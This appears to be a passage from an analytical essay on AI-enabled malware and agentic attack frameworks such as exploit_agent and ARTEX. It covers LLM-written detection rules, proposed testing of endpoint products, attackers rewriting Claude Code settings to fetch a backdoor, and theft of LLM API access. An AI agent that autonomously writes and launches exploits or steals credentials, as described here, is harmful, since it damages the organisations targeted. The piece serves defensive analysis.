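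Academic work offers better numbers for malware in general. *Trident* (2026) describes a detector that uses a language model to read a sandbox report on a malicious file, pick out the suspicious behaviour and write detection rules for it. Rules and a model then classify new files. In the paper's tests, the method caught 93.6% of malware and wrongly flagged 0.24% of harmless files. Some of the rules the language model wrote had very high false-positive rates, so using every rule gave poor results.

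Even a false-alarm rate of 0.24% would produce many false alarms in a large company. If one in 10,000 new programs is malicious, Trident would raise about 24 false alarms for each malicious program. It would also have trouble with malware whose API key no longer works, because a sandbox report can't include commands that the malware never received. The published figures for general malware don't show how often this would happen.

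Researchers could test Unit 42's argument directly by running LAMEHUG in a closed laboratory with a working model, recording the commands the model generates, and putting the same commands in an ordinary script. If AI makes no difference to how malware executes, an endpoint product should catch LAMEHUG and the script about equally often. The researchers would need to repeat the test with fresh model replies, because one set of commands might match the product's rules and another might not. They would also need newly compiled files, so that the product couldn't recognise LAMEHUG by its hash.

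Thirty runs without a miss would put the miss rate below about 10%, with 95% confidence. The researchers should also run several coding assistants on ordinary programming jobs, since a product that blocks every program that contacts a model would get a perfect detection score but be useless to a software company. Reporting how far each attack got before the product reacted would be more informative than a yes or no, because an alert that arrives after the malware has uploaded the documents still counts as a detection.

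### From malware to attack frameworks

Google's two autumn reports describe a different threat. According to Help Net Security, the September report includes a break-in that Mandiant investigated in the second quarter of 2026. An attacker inside an organisation's cloud used an AI coding chatbot and written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of other organisations' credentials in less than six hours. The AI agents managed the scanning, fixed errors and changed IP addresses without help. Google's analysts still hadn't seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets.

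Google Threat Intelligence Group went further on 16 November, in a report that said agentic activity was crossing "a significant threshold". Its main example was exploit_agent, a framework found on an exposed server. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026) explains that exploit_agent compares web applications' code before and after a security update, looks for the flaw the update fixed, then writes and runs an exploit. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee calls it the first example her team has identified of an attacker automating all these steps with LLMs.

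Google seems to reserve "fully autonomous" for attacks that go further than Exploit_agent, which automates the break-in but may leave a person to decide what to do afterwards. A comment in Exploit_agent's settings also called the work a pilot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months.

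These frameworks and their API keys are on the attacker's server, so the victim's computer holds no key or prompt and makes no connection to a model provider. It may receive an exploit or a short program that a model has just written. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the frameworks have models write each payload for a single use, which makes payload hashes almost useless. Exploit_agent kept its API keys in a labelled settings file, so the providers could have revoked them, but the framework could also use local models.

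The November report seems to have added little about malware that queries a model from the victim's computer. Help Net Security's detailed account mentions no new family of such malware. The closest item is a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that used leaked credentials to make millions of LLM API calls in about 24 hours before the credentials were revoked. Help Net Security presents this as theft of model access and doesn't describe the botnet acting on the replies.

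In another case, suspected North Korean attackers changed Claude Code's settings in their victims' code repositories so that starting the tool downloaded a backdoor called SOMBERMEME. The settings alone could have started the download, so the attack may not have used a model. A detection rule that exempts everything Claude Code does would miss the download.

Attackers do not appear to have abandoned LLM-enabled malware. Google's research on LLMjacking described a backdoor of this kind in the same month, and Talos had reported CLOSEDQUORUM in September. Frameworks may be more useful to attackers at present because one copy on a server can attack many organisations, and its operator doesn't have to put an API key where victims can find it.

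The most widely reported framework is ARTEX, an open-source tool for authorised security testing that appeared in July 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* cites a count of more than 130 variants by late November. Microsoft has seen several state-backed groups use it. Attackers are also using the CAIRN framework, which is not the Talos search toolkit of the same name.

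So far, the evidence on ARTEX mostly supports Unit 42's preference for behavioural detection. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports Microsoft's view that the tool uses existing techniques and does not try to hide them by default. When one group tried to guess passwords for Microsoft 365 accounts, it produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, peaking at 2,900 a minute. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has no security product to sell, also found that such frameworks generate heavy traffic and are easier to detect. Like Google, it warned that later ones may be stealthier.

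But the signs are often in sign-in records and web server logs, which software on employees' laptops may not monitor. Defenders also have very little time. In another case that Microsoft described, an AI agent took five minutes to go from searching GitHub for secrets to taking data from a company's cloud store of keys and passwords. A correct alert in the first minute could still fail to prevent the theft if nobody reads it for an hour.

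Providers may be unable to help with these attacks. In *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, Vehent (2026) notes that recent ARTEX campaigns used mid-level open-weight models, and that closing accounts doesn't work when attackers run the models themselves. He recommends stricter control over the accounts that programs use, and detection that combines several uncertain signals.

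Google also has a commercial interest in this threat. Its announcement of the November report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), promotes a product, Google AI Threat Defense. The two companies' evidence is biased in opposite directions. Mandiant often investigates after an attacker has got in, so its cases overrepresent attacks that defences failed to stop. Unit 42 searched protected computers for files that researchers already knew about, which favours attacks that defences can recognise.
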